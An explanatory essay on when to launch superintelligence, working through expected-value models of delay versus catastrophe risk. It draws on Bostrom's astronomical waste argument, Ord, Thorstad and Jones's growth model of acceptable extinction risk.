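# Does rushing to superintelligent AI forfeit its benefits? How delay and the risk of catastrophe change the expected gain

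## The choice between launching sooner and launching later

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build it within the coming decade, according to the preamble of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition against rushing towards it. Some writers call the same development artificial general intelligence (AGI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses both terms in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) without drawing an exact line between them.

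People hope most for medical advances. Bostrom expects a superintelligence that reliably does what people want to find cures for all diseases and therapies that restore old people to youthful health. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, says he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. Such a superintelligence might also help prevent wars or counter new bioweapons. These are all forecasts, since nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the size of the benefits is an assumption in every calculation about when to launch.

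Superintelligence might also kill everyone, or leave people alive but permanently unable to achieve most of the value the future could have had. Either outcome counts as an existential catastrophe. Launch is the point at which superintelligence goes into wide use, and launch risk is the probability that launching at a given date causes an existential catastrophe. Bostrom concedes that there may never be one launch moment, because developers may release stronger systems gradually, but he treats launch as a single event to make the trade-off easier to see. This simplification leaves out the possibility that people would notice an early failure during a gradual release and turn back.

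### Postponed gains and forfeited gains

Arguments about speed often confuse delaying a benefit, which causes some people to miss it, with losing it permanently. Suppose a cure for Alzheimer's disease would come in 2040 if developers hurried and in 2045 if they did not. Waiting would deny the cure to five years of patients, which is a grave loss, but every later patient would get it. If the hurried launch killed everyone, nobody would be left to benefit from a cure.

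Writers use the phrase "astronomical waste" for two different quantities. Bostrom coined it for the value lost while humanity delays using the resources of the universe. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* (2023) collects examples of later writers who use it for the value that extinction would destroy, and offers "astronomical stakes" as a separate name for that. The two quantities differ enormously, so a reader who confuses them can draw the wrong conclusion about how fast to proceed.

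The loss a delay causes also depends on whose loss is counted. A delay that only postpones the gains of superintelligence for humanity forfeits them for everyone who dies in the meantime. Amodei writes, for example, that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. Much of the dispute over timing comes from people considering different groups' losses.

Waiting could forfeit the gains for everyone if it never ended. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous essayist wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress now depends on a self-reinforcing cycle of investment and that investors are easily scared off. In wolajacy's view, a pause (a deliberate, temporary halt to training or launching the most capable systems) would therefore probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with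 people around me*, thinks the risk of a very long stop is low, because forever is a long time and people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Neither estimates the probability of such a stop. wolajacy's mechanism would cause only a long postponement, because the essay allows that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would continue after investment collapsed. For the loss to be permanent, something else would have to keep blocking development. Bostrom suggests one candidate, a tightly enforced global ban that leaves no place where development could continue.

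Delaying superintelligence would not delay all of AI's benefits. 80,000 Hours explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) that if developers stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use the present ones in laboratories and offices. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a proposed slowdown, expect AI frozen at today's capabilities to produce a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years. If they are right, the loss from delay is only what superintelligence would add to the benefits of existing systems, which is less than the whole list of hoped-for cures.

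### What a launch date is worth

To compare dates one needs a common measure, and the usual one is expected value: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, then add up the results. A ticket with a one-in-four chance of paying 100 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 25. For a launch at date T the calculation is

V(T) = G × S(T) × (1 − P(T)) × D(T)

Here G is the size of the benefit, and S(T) is the chance of still being around at time T to receive it. P(T) is the risk that a launch at T goes badly, so 1 − P(T) is the chance that it goes well. D(T) is any discount for delay.

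Two of these terms shrink as time passes. S(T) falls because of background risk, the yearly chance of losing the benefit while waiting, whether through a person's death or humanity's extinction from some other cause. D(T) falls if the chooser applies a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a later benefit counts for less than the same benefit now. But waiting also allows time to reduce launch risk, and the rate of safety progress is the fraction by which that risk falls in each year of further safety work.

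If the prize is worth 100 and launching today carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, launching today is worth 100 × 0.80, or 80. Suppose that five years of safety work would halve the risk to 10 percent, a rate of safety progress of about 13 percent a year. The launch would then be worth 90 to anyone certain to be there for it. If waiting loses 2 percent of the prize a year, about 90.4 percent of it remains after five years, so waiting is worth 90 × 0.904, or about 81, slightly more than launching today. If waiting loses 3 percent a year, 85.9 percent remains and waiting is worth about 77, so launching today is better. The two choices are equal at a loss of roughly 2.3 percent a year.

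Other waits, with launch risk falling at the same steady rate, give these values:

| Years of waiting | Launch risk | Value if waiting loses 0.1% a year | Value if it loses 2% a year | Value if it loses 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 1 | 17.4% | 82.5 | 80.9 | 80.1 |
| 3 | 13.2% | 86.5 | 81.7 | 79.2 |
| 5 | 10% | 89.6 | 81.4 | 77.3 |
| 10 | 5% | 94.1 | 77.6 | 70.1 |
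| 20 | 1.25% | 96.8 | 65.9 | 53.7 |

Whether to wait depends on how fast the launch risk falls and how fast waiting reduces the benefits. The first year of waiting raises the chance of a good launch from 80 to 82.6 percent, a proportional gain of 3.2 percent, which outweighs a yearly loss of 2 percent and narrowly outweighs one of 3 percent. By the fifth year the proportional gain has dropped to 1.7 percent, so at either rate of loss the extra year does more harm than good. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives the general rule that waiting improves the odds as long as the proportional gain in the chance of a good launch exceeds the background risk, and that the time to launch is when the two are equal.

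The value of a given rate of safety progress depends on the initial risk. Halving a risk of 4 percent over five years raises the chance of success only from 96 to 98 percent, and a loss of about 0.4 percent of the benefits per year of delay would cancel that gain. Halving a risk of 80 percent over the same period triples the chance of success, from 20 to 60 percent, so waiting is worthwhile unless it loses nearly 20 percent of the benefits per year. Two people who agree on the rate of safety progress and the yearly loss from delay can still disagree about when to launch because one thinks the current risk is small.

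The size of the gain, however, does not affect how the launch dates rank. G multiplies the value of every launch date, so a gain ten times as large makes each row of the table ten times as large and leaves their order unchanged. By this reckoning, large gains are a reason to launch at some point and an equally strong reason to keep the launch from going wrong, but they are not a reason to hurry.

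The expression omits the value of life lived during the wait, which matters little if the prize is centuries of healthy life but a good deal if the prize is modest. It counts every failed launch as zero, although some futures could be worse than extinction. In this expression, a sure 80 also counts the same as an 80 percent chance of 100. Many people would prefer the sure 80, because each further unit of income or life adds less value for them than the one before. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and it makes people averse to gambles.

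Launch risk also doesn't fall simply because time passes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the chance of disaster depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI, rather than being fixed. He also thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, but makes sense now that models are capable enough to study. If he is right, a year of delay reduces risk by different amounts at different times, and the steady 13 percent in the example is a simplification.

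### Whose prize, and whose risk

The columns of the table involve a moral question about whose lives count. A person-affecting view counts only benefits and harms to people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts the lives of people whose existence depends on our choice, so it includes all the generations that an extinction would prevent.

On a person-affecting view, the relevant background risk is mostly ordinary mortality. Bostrom's 2026 paper assumes that the average person alive has 40 years left, which makes the yearly chance of death about 2.5 percent. At that rate, waiting five years in the example is worth 79.3, slightly less than launching today, while waiting one year is worth 80.5, slightly more. On an impersonal view, later people can still enjoy the benefits if individuals die, so the relevant risk is that humanity dies out from other causes.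 Binder uses 0.1 percent a year as an illustration. At that rate, with the same launch risk and safety work, waiting five years is worth 89.6, and even waiting 20 years is much better than launching now. Bostrom had earlier argued from the impersonal view, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), that safety matters far more than speed.

Both figures can be disputed. Mortality is well measured, but medical advances made without superintelligence could lower it. The 0.1 percent yearly extinction rate was chosen to show how the model behaves, and there are no past human extinctions to check it against.

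The same calculation can include the possibility that a pause never ends, as one more chance of losing everything. If the background risk is 2 percent a year, waiting five years beats launching today by so little that a chance of about 1.7 percent of never launching would erase the advantage. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, it would take a chance of nearly 11 percent. So the disagreement between Grace and wolajacy matters most to people for whom the choice was already close.

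### The positions in dispute

Four positions recur in the debate. The first is to launch as soon as possible, because waiting does more harm than it prevents, according to its supporters. wolajacy adds that the present may be the best chance anyone will get. The second, which Bostrom favours in his 2026 paper, is to develop the capability fast and then pause briefly before launch, when researchers can examine the actual system. The third is to slow down now, as Amodei proposes. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The fourth, which the Future of Life Institute's statement calls for, is to ban superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

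Proposals to slow AI development differ in how much delay they seek. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's call. Amodei wants training to continue at a pace that leaves time for safety work, and he regards an outright pause as infeasible and undesirable. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan that would stretch development that might otherwise take a single year over perhaps a decade. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, calls for a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland disagrees with Amodei largely about how fast safety work will progress. He does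 not believe that a year or two is enough to learn with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe, and he expects that making the risk very small would take many years.

Proposed bans also differ in whether they would postpone the benefits of superintelligence or forfeit them. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's statement, who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), are asking for a conditional postponement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would prohibit superintelligence permanently (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Such a law would forfeit the benefits as well as avoid the danger, unless a later Congress repealed it.

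People can oppose slowing down for reasons other than the gains. President Trump, as quoted in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, wants to keep the American lead over China and says that "whoever wins AI, wins". His claim is about who launches, and the expression has no separate term for that. Who launches can affect the result only through the launch risk and the prize, if a rival's launch would be more dangerous or its benefits less widely shared. In that case, a country that waits alone may simply let a rival launch on the same date.

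## The argument from the size of the future

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* first argues for haste but ends up arguing for safety. It is about technological development in general, and applies to superintelligence to the extent that launching it earlier would let people settle other star systems sooner.

### From wasted starlight to safety

Bostrom starts from the premise that stars are pouring out energy that nobody uses, and that can't support anyone once it has dissipated. He adds that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could use it to sustain people living worthwhile lives. If he is right on both points, then for each year that passes before humanity spreads into space, it loses the lives that the year's energy would have supported.

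To estimate the loss, he considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumes it contains about ten trillion (10^13) stars. He makes one estimate for minds running on computers and a more cautious one for biological humans.

| | Minds on computers | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Number each star could support | 10^25 (10^42 computer operations a second, at 10^17 per mind) | 10^10 |
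| Number alive at once | 10^38 | 10^23 |
| Potential lives lost per second of delay | about 10^29 | over 10^13 |

The moral premises are that these lives would be worth living, that each person's welfare counts in full however many others exist, and that a good life counts the same whenever someone lives it. Bostrom thinks the waste would still be enormous under weaker versions of these premises, and he allows for some discounting of later goods. But a constant discount rate would undermine the comparison he goes on to make. At 1 percent a year, an endless stream of value is worth only a hundred times its yearly amount, so nothing beyond the first few centuries would matter much.

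On these premises, settling the supercluster one second sooner would add at least ten trillion lives, which is more good than almost any charity could do. Bostrom denies that this gives a utilitarian, who wants the largest possible total of welfare, enough reason to push technology forward as fast as possible, because humanity might never settle the supercluster at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays anyone can realistically influence last years or decades. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

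The figure follows from a short calculation. Suppose the settled future would have a steady value for a billion years and then end on a fixed date. A delay of d years loses d/1,000,000,000 of it, while one more percentage point of survival adds 1/100 of it. These are equal when

d = 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years

Someone who starts with an 80 percent chance of success should accept a slightly longer delay, about 12.3 million years, because going from 80 to 81 percent is a proportionally larger improvement. The number of lives cancels out, as the size of the prize did in the launch calculation, but the length of the future matters. If the future lasted only a thousand years, the same percentage point would justify a delay of just ten years.

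Bostrom's figure of ten million years accounts only for lost time, but waiting that long would also expose people to other dangers. At a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, the rate Binder used for illustration, ten years of waiting would cancel the one-percentage-point reduction in risk. For someone who counts future lives in full, Bostrom's comparison shows that lost time is a negligible reason to hurry, but it doesn't justify an arbitrarily long delay. The case for waiting depends on whether it removes more risk than it adds.

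Bostrom says that a person-affecting view changes the conclusion. If nobody now alive will live long enough to use the resources of space, extinction would shorten existing people's lives by about 40 years on average. He considers that loss similar in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but not overriding. If some people now alive might live that long, perhaps because medicine halts ageing, they could lose an enormous future either through extinction or by dying before the technology arrives. He considers it overconfident to put the chance of their surviving that long below about 1 percent, so on this view speed matters as well as safety.

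### The galaxies that waiting puts out of reach

Bostrom's calculation leaves out another loss from waiting. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant galaxies are passing beyond the range of anything that could leave Earth. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that a light signal sent today could eventually reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away, a region containing about 20 billion galaxies. Each year, the region's radius shrinks by about one light year and its volume by about one part in five billion. About three galaxies become permanently unreachable each year.

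| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |

Ord notes that each second of delay puts thousands of stars out of reach. But he thinks the proportion lost is what matters for most purposes, and in *The precipice* (2020) he had already argued that the receding galaxies do not justify "a grand strategy of haste". A year of waiting would make up for this loss if it raised the chance of success by one part in five billion, or if it improved the speed of the spacecraft or the quality of what people did on arrival by the same proportion. With a billion-year future, this loss of space and Bostrom's loss of time together come to about 1.2 parts in a billion for each year of delay. Raising the chance of success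 by one percentage point would then justify a wait of a little over eight million years, down from ten million when only the loss of time is counted.

The physics behind these figures is standard but not certain. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the boundary of the reachable region, called the event horizon, at a redshift of about 1.8, the same value Ord gives. (Redshift measures how far expansion has stretched a galaxy's light.) The encyclopedia also explains that an event horizon exists only if the expansion keeps accelerating. Ord warns that some evidence casts doubt on the standard model of the universe, and that his limits may not hold if the acceleration does not last. In that case there would be no event horizon, and waiting would lose even less of the reachable universe.

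It is also uncertain whether anyone could make these journeys at all. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that a civilisation could take Mercury apart within about 31 years, build solar collectors from the material, and then use no more than about six hours of the Sun's output to launch small self-copying probes towards every galaxy within range. They estimate that the probes could reach 116 million galaxies if launched at 50 percent of the speed of light, 762 million at 80 percent, and about 4.1 billion at 99 percent. Increasing the speed from 50 to 80 percent therefore multiplies the number of reachable galaxies by more than six, whereas by Ord's figures a delay of a billion years reduces it by only a fifth. A civilisation that wanted to reach as much of the universe as possible would do better to spend a few thousand years improving its probes than to leave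 early with poor ones.

Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as the weakest part of the design. They say travel beyond the Local Group would become difficult if large dust particles were ten times as common as they assume. Gravity holds together the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which includes the Milky Way, so the expansion of the universe will never carry them away from one another. If humanity could go no further, waiting would not put any galaxies out of reach, and the only remaining loss would be the one Bostrom originally described, the energy of stars burning in the meantime.

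### When hurrying brings the end forward

Bostrom's calculation assumes that the future ends on a fixed date, so that starting sooner gives people more of it. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) examines what happens without that assumption. He imagines a burst of progress that puts everything (science, the economy, institutions and morals) one year ahead of where it would have been. Since life has generally been improving, every later year would then be better. Whether humanity gains overall depends on whether its end also comes a year sooner.

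The difference shows up with small numbers. Suppose humanity has five periods left and the quality of life rises by one unit in each.

| | Quality of life in each period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 |
| Progress one period ahead, end date unchanged | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 20 |
| Progress one period ahead, end one period sooner | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 14 |

If humanity's end date is fixed, as it would be if the Sun burning out or an asteroid caused it, faster progress replaces a period at today's quality of life with one at the highest quality yet. If progress itself causes the end, faster progress brings that end forward, and people lose a period at today's quality and get nothing in return. Ord's examples of such an end include nuclear war, resource exhaustion, and a technology that leads to extinction soon after its discovery. A superintelligence that killed everyone at launch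 would also fit. Launching it a year earlier would bring forward both the expected benefits and the catastrophe, and the people killed would lose a year of ordinary life.

Ord says he is not arguing against progress. He wants its advocates to notice that, although progress has made lives better in the past, we cannot learn from the historical record whether it will also shorten humanity's future. Applying a discount rate would restore a case for hurrying, but he finds that case troubling because people living now would gain at the expense of those who come last.

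In the example, though, hurrying gains five units if the end date is fixed and loses only one if the end would come sooner too. Hurrying therefore has the higher expected value as long as the chance of an earlier end is below five in six. The better life could eventually become, the more this calculation favours speed. Ord lists the amount at stake in each case among the things that still need modelling, and in this example it weakens his objection considerably.

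This defence of speed works only if hurrying changes when things happen but not how likely they are. In a future of a billion years, making everything happen one year sooner adds roughly a billionth to its total value. If hurrying also leaves less time for safety work and raises launch risk by even a hundredth of a percentage point, the expected loss is about a hundred thousand times that gain. The choice then depends on the chance of catastrophe, as in Bostrom's comparison.

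Proposals to slow AI would also slow only some kinds of progress. Ord uses the term "differential progress" for speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others. He points out that if advancing everything together would do harm but advancing certain parts would do good, then advancing the rest must do even more harm. He suggests this could be a reason to promote moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even to delay technology, science and economic growth. A pause that also stopped safety research would leave launch risk unchanged.

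### If every century is dangerous

Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years also assumes that humanity, if it survives its present dangers, can expect to last a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this assumption in *High risk, low reward*. He argues that if existential risk stays high, reducing it is less valuable, because the future that is saved will probably be short anyway. Many people who think the risk is high draw the opposite conclusion, that reducing it is overwhelmingly valuable.

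His simplest model gives every century the same value, v, and the same chance of extinction, r. The expected value of the future beyond the present century's risk is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20 percent per century, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving the first century, 64 percent of surviving two and 51.2 percent of surviving three. Adding up these chances over all future centuries gives an expected future of four centuries. Halving the risk for this century only, from 20 to 10 percent, would raise each chance by an eighth and the total to 4.5 centuries, a gain of half a century. Removing this century's risk altogether would gain one century, the most that any reduction confined to this century can achieve.

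The same model gives an exchange rate to set beside Bostrom's. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01/r centuries:

| Risk in every century | Expected value of the future | Worth of one percentage point less risk this century |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 centuries | 5 years |
| 2% | 49 centuries | 50 years |
| 0.1% | 999 centuries | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 10 million | about 10 million centuries | 10 million years |

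Bostrom's ten million years follow only if the risk in each later century is about one in ten million. Thorstad notes that Ord puts the total risk for this century at one in six, so the size of the future depends almost entirely on whether the risk falls in later centuries.

Thorstad tests whether the conclusion would hold if centuries became more valuable over time. The resulting gains are substantial but not astronomical. If the value of a century grew with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth, to 18 percent, would be worth 4.5 present centuries. The same proportional cut would be worth nearly 50,000 if the risk were 0.2 percent. If value grew with the cube, as it might while settlers spread in all directions, the cut from 20 to 18 percent would be worth about 60 present centuries.

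His conclusion is about how much effort existential risk deserves compared with causes such as poverty, and he does not discuss when to launch superintelligence. His objection has less force for that decision than it might seem. A constant risk of 20 percent per century is about 0.22 percent a year, which becomes the background risk in the launch calculation. In the earlier example, where a launch risk of 20 percent halves every five years, the best wait is then about 18 years, which raises the value of launching from 80 to about 94.5. A shorter future reduces the benefit of a successful launch but gives no extra reason to launch early.

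The objection does limit how long a delay the impersonal view can support. A ten-year delay would lose about 2.2 percent of the expected value, so it would have to reduce launch risk by nearly two percentage points to be worthwhile. On Bostrom's figure alone, a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point would justify the same delay. The higher threshold is somewhat too high, because estimates of total existential risk such as Ord's include the danger from AI itself, which should not be counted again as a risk of waiting for AI.

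### Whether the danger passes

The usual reply to Thorstad is that risk will not stay constant. On what he calls the time of perils hypothesis, an idea often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before learning to handle that power, and those who survive this stage will be much safer. Thorstad accepts that the hypothesis could restore an enormous value to reducing risk, provided that the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. His figures for cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent, in centuries of present value, show how much depends on these conditions:

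| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% per century | Later risk 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the danger never passed, the same cut would be worth 0.1 of a century, as in the bottom row. Thorstad compares the short period to a weekend on which you have a 20 percent chance of dying each day, with a long and happy life to follow if you survive. You would have good reason to make great efforts to survive that weekend. If the danger lasted a year at the same daily odds, you would almost certainly die whatever you did about today's risk, and it would be wiser to enjoy the time you had.

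Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly. People who consider risk high today usually blame powerful new technology, and later technology should be more powerful still. Growing wisdom might help, but he finds the accounts of how it would cut risk many times over too vague to rely on. Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand, and an engineered pandemic or a hostile superintelligence could probably reach a colony on Mars. Economic growth might also shorten the dangerous period by making societies willing to spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments that the danger will pass quickly, but he does not find it convincing.

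A superintelligence might itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every other risk. This is the possibility most relevant to launching superintelligence, but he sets it aside in a footnote, saying only that the question is too complicated for his paper. If a superintelligence could end the dangerous period, a successful launch would be worth far more than his constant-risk model allows, because it would make possible the long, safe future that Bostrom had in mind.

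That possibility gives both sides an argument. Those who favour speed can say that each year without superintelligence leaves humanity exposed to dangers it would have removed, while those who favour caution can say that a failed launch would destroy the long future it was meant to secure. The launch calculation combines the two arguments. If the risk from other dangers is 20 percent per century, waiting loses about 0.22 percent of the expected value a year, however long and safe the future after launch would be. Waiting is worthwhile as long as safety work improves the odds of a successful launch by more than that each year. Bostrom's figure of ten million years would apply again only if humanity could also wait safely.

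Nobody has seen a civilisation pass through such a period, so both the constant risk and the later fall are assumptions. It would be surprising if the risk stayed at exactly the same level for thousands of years, but Thorstad's main point fails only if the risk drops very far, and soon.

### Surviving with most of the value lost

In the arguments so far, a future is either lost or won, but an existential catastrophe can also leave survivors. In *Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a future in which humanity survives but arranges things badly can lose most of its value. If they are right, haste could forfeit the gains of superintelligence without killing anyone.

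Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* gives a way to compare such losses with extinction. It plots humanity's value at each moment as a curve over time and measures the whole future's value by the area under the curve. Extinction cuts the curve short, while a bad political order or bad values could lower it for as long as they last. To account for a lower curve, the launch calculation must also multiply by the share of the best achievable value that a surviving civilisation reaches.

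Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving the launch and would then reach 40 percent of the best possible value. The expected value is 36 percent of the best possible. Raising the chance of survival to 100 percent would increase this to 40 percent, while raising the value reached after survival from 40 to 50 percent would increase it to 45 percent. With a billion years ahead, raising the value reached after survival from 40 to just 41 percent would be worth a delay of about 24 million years, if waiting carried no other risk.

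A bad arrangement matters this much only if it lasts, and the literature on space settlement gives some reasons why it might. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes go directly to distant galaxies, so at most about two rounds of settlement separate the founding culture from its most remote descendants. They think this would leave little opportunity for the colonies' aims to diverge from the founders'. They also suggest that a single decision-maker could set a programme for the probes that nobody could later change. Ord also raises the opposite possibility, that values might drift over billions of years until the original aims are lost, and says it is unclear whether this would be good or bad. Drift would make both early mistakes and early successes less permanent.

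Quality is harder to judge than survival because people agree about what extinction is but disagree about which political order or values would waste the future. They also have no data for estimating the 40 percent in the example. A delay improves quality if people use the time to settle who will control superintelligence and how to share its benefits, but reduces it if control passes in the meantime to a government or company that would use superintelligence worse.

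## Growth models: how much risk faster growth would justify

The size of the benefit affects how much risk is worth taking to launch at all, because people could lose the lives they already have. It did not affect the best date in the launch calculation, where every option ended in a launch. To weigh the benefit against the risk, economists put income, extra years of life and the risk of extinction on one scale.

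Stanford economist Charles Jones built such a model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper published the next year in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). In it, a single planner who wants to maximize total welfare chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use makes everyone richer but carries a small chance of killing everyone. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and any survivors then live at the new standard of living permanently. Because the model leaves out timing, it can show how much AI use is worth the risk but not how soon to build the AI.

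### The stopping rule

Suppose AI raises consumption (what people spend on goods and services) at a yearly rate g and carries a yearly extinction risk δ. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). If a year of life at consumption c has the value u(c), and death has the value zero, the planner chooses T to maximise

W(T) = e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

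The number of people and the discount rate multiply W equally for every T, so they don't affect the choice. One more year of AI raises the value of life by g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. It also brings a chance δ of losing u(c). The planner should stop when the gain and the loss are equal:

δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c), which rearranges to u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

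The left side of the rearranged equation is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States. American policymakers value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each remaining year, and consumption per person is around $40,000 a year.

Jones assumes that AI would raise growth to 10 percent a year, from the 2 percent that Americans have averaged for 150 years, and that it would carry a 1 percent yearly risk. The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is then 10, so the planner should run the AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six now. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the ratio is 5, which is already below six, so the planner should never start. The planner should start only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7 percent. Jones says he made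 up both risk figures.

How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often describe this with a number called risk aversion, γ. When γ = 1, value rises with the logarithm of consumption, and a higher γ makes it level off sooner. If today's consumption is 1, the two main cases are as follows.

- With logarithmic utility, u(c) = 6 + ln c, and the value of a year of life in years of consumption is also 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c = 4, so consumption has grown 55-fold. At 10 percent a year that takes 40 years, and the risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.
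- With γ = 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c, and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when c = 11/7, so consumption has grown by 57 percent. That takes 4.5 years, and the risk of extinction is 4.4 percent.

These match the figures in the paper, which rounds the last one to 4 percent. With γ = 3 the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2 percent.

Working out W for other running times shows how much the planner gains by the gamble:

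| Years of AI | Consumption (today = 1) | Chance of survival | Expected value, logarithmic utility | Expected value, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.5 | 1.57 | 95.6% | 6.17 | 6.08 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 90.5% | 6.33 | 6.00 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 81.9% | 6.55 | 5.62 |
| 40 | 54.6 | 67.0% | 6.70 | 4.68 |

Even with logarithmic utility, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction raises expected value by only 12 percent. Stopping after 20 years would achieve more than three-quarters of that gain with an 18 percent risk of extinction. The one-in-three result is therefore weaker support for taking that much risk than it seems, because the planner would lose little by being much more careful.

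### Why the answer swings so far

Under logarithmic utility, each 2.7-fold increase in consumption raises utility by the same amount, however rich people already are. With γ = 2, utility cannot exceed 7, and Americans are already at 6. More wealth could improve their lives by at most a sixth, so in this simple model even infinite consumption would not justify a one-off risk above one in seven.

Jones confirms this in a richer model, where the planner chooses once between adopting AI and never adopting it, and consumption grows by 2 percent a year without it. Ordinary growth would deliver half of the possible gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk from one in seven to one in fourteen, or 7.1 percent. But if γ is 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this result unappealing.

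So the answer depends heavily on γ, and there is no consensus on its value. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from the economic literature. With that value, the stopping rule gives about 8 years of AI and a risk of 7.8 percent. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found the same divide in a separate model. When γ is above 1, their planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. When γ is at or below 1, the planner tolerates much more risk, and the amount depends more on growth. The result therefore isn't specific to one model, though the agreement is not new evidence about how much people value wealth.

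The ceiling may not be fixed, because economists estimate γ from choices among existing goods and superintelligence might create new ones. Someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine. If new products keep raising the ceiling, growth is worth more risk than the figures for γ = 2 suggest.

The value of a year of life also rises with income, so poorer people, for whom extra income matters more, would accept a larger risk from AI than richer people. Jones builds on his work with Robert Hall, *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), which argued that people spend a growing share of their income on health as they get richer because another purchase adds little to a comfortable year, while another year of life remains worth having. In an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, *At what point do we decide AI’s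 risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. These differences create a conflict, because a risk of extinction falls on everyone, including people who would not have accepted it. A model in which one planner chooses for everyone leaves this conflict out.

### Longer life as the prize

The acceptable risk rises sharply if AI also helps people live longer. In the richer model, Jones starts from a death rate of 1 percent a year, which means a life expectancy of 100 years, and supposes that AI halves the death rate. The table gives the highest one-time extinction risk at which adopting AI is better than never adopting it.

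| | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

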